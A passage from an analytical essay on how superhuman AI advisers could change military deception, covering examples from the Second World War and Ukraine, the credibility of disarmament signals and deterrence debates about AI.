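The owner of an oracle can also use it to plan deceptions. The owner could ask which details a fake army lacks, what a particular foreign analyst would conclude from a set of reports, or which of two lies would be harder to check. British planners in 1944 answered such questions with a small staff and a supply of decrypted messages. An oracle could check a whole false story for contradictions before anyone used the story.

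If only one side has a superhuman adviser, the adviser's help with deception may benefit that side more than its help with detecting lies. An analyst can detect a lie only if some evidence against it gets through, and a deceiver can choose to lie about subjects where it knows none will. If both sides have similar advisers, the result depends more on who controls the channels, or on randomised plans that stop each side from predicting the other.

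An AI that is good at working out secrets may still be bad at keeping them. In the board game The Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word and give clues about it. The remaining player, the Chameleon, tries to guess the word, while the others try to identify the Chameleon without giving the word away. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports that language models playing the Chameleon guessed the word about 87 per cent of the time. The models that knew the word won only 6 per cent of games, when minimal cooperation should have won them about 23 per cent. Newer models may be much better at this, and a parlour game is very different from a military campaign, but the result counts against assuming that AI will automatically favour hiders.

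Using an oracle in this way also creates a new secret to protect. To plan a good deception, the oracle needs accurate information about the owner's real forces as well as the false story. A spy who obtained this information would learn both, along with which channels the owner controlled.

### What the deceiver pays

A false radio call like Maurin's takes almost no resources. Larger deceptions use troops, aircraft and factories that could have done something else, and Geist and Blumenthal think this is one reason commanders have often avoided them. To support Fortitude, for example, the Allies dropped bombs around Calais that they could have used on the defences of Normandy. If the enemy recognises the deception, the deceiver has wasted these resources and may have revealed what it wanted to hide.

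The balance can also change quickly. Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy drone at less than $10,000, and that of a Western interceptor missile at between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A $500,000 missile fired at a decoy costs Ukraine at least fifty times what the decoy cost Russia. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, which didn't require it to get better at recognising decoys. One is a drone that costs about $2,500, which may be less than the decoy it destroys.

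A deceiver can also mislead its own side, since it has to keep the secret from most of the people it works with. The usual example is from 1916. In the common account, British naval intelligence spread false reports of a landing on the Belgian coast, and the Germans moved troops there in response. Other British officials, who did not know about the feint, mistook the troop movements for preparations to invade England.

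The connection between the feint and the scare is uncertain. *The invasion of England* (Sutherland, 2016) reproduces a doctor's memoir that gives a different cause for an alarm that year at Deal, on the Kent coast. The local general received a warning that English-speaking enemies in British uniform were about to land nearby. Marines manned the trenches for two nights, and three elderly volunteers died of pneumonia after keeping watch. The War Office then discovered that it had sent a warning about enemy spies, but somebody had left out the word "spies" in transmission. The doctor does not mention a feint or explain why the War Office expected spies, so a feint may have contributed to the alarm or had nothing to do with it.

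AI could make such accidents more common. If a government fills the public web with false reports about its army, its allies' AI systems will read them too, and so will its own. It can give its own oracle a list of the lies, but each ally it shares the list with makes a leak more likely. The false signals that Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding to genuine radio traffic create the same problem for the units that use the radio.

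### When honest signals stop working

Governments sometimes want their rivals to know the truth. A country with no plans to attack wants others to believe that, and a country that has destroyed its missiles wants credit for it. Good deception makes it harder to convince a rival of either, because the rival has to consider how easily a liar could have sent the same signal.

Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a country has destroyed its missiles, and the country then gives a public demonstration that it has. A country that has destroyed them can always give this demonstration, and one that hasn't can fake it with probability *q*. After seeing the demonstration, the rival should think the missiles have been destroyed with probability 1/(1 + *q*).

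| Chance that a cheat could fake the demonstration | How strongly the rival should believe it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

The honest country loses most of its credibility as fake demonstrations improve, even if it has never faked one. The rival's superhuman adviser restores this credibility only if it finds a difference between real and fake demonstrations.

Geist and Blumenthal expected this to make the world more nervous. Countries that couldn't measure one another's strength would stay on alert longer, spend more, exhaust their forces, and distrust even sincere offers of transparency. An American special operations leader similarly warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception raised the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

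Deception can also make war less likely. An attacker that can never be sure of having found every missile has a strong reason not to strike first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts this argument, made by Geist, with the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan leaves the dispute open but notes that deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats. A country must convince its rival that holding back is safe, which is hard if the rival can't tell what the country's weapons or AI systems will do.

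The same difficulty applies to AI itself. A government that wants to deter a rival from building a superintelligent system needs a reliable sign of how close the rival is, and Lonergan doubts it would have one. A country could hide an advanced project to avoid an attack, but that possibility would make it harder for a country without such a project to prove it had none.

States can agree not to deceive each other about some things. In their arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and not to deliberately conceal anything in ways that made it harder to check compliance. They remained free to deceive each other about almost everything else. A similar promise would be harder to make about AI, because the same chips and software serve civilian and military purposes, and private companies own most of them.

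Even an honest channel reveals more than it is meant to when the other side has a superhuman adviser. An inspector who visits a missile base to count launchers also sees the roads, the guards and the habits of the crews. A human inspector might report little more than the number, but a superhuman adviser given photographs from the visit could work out where the launchers go when they leave the base.
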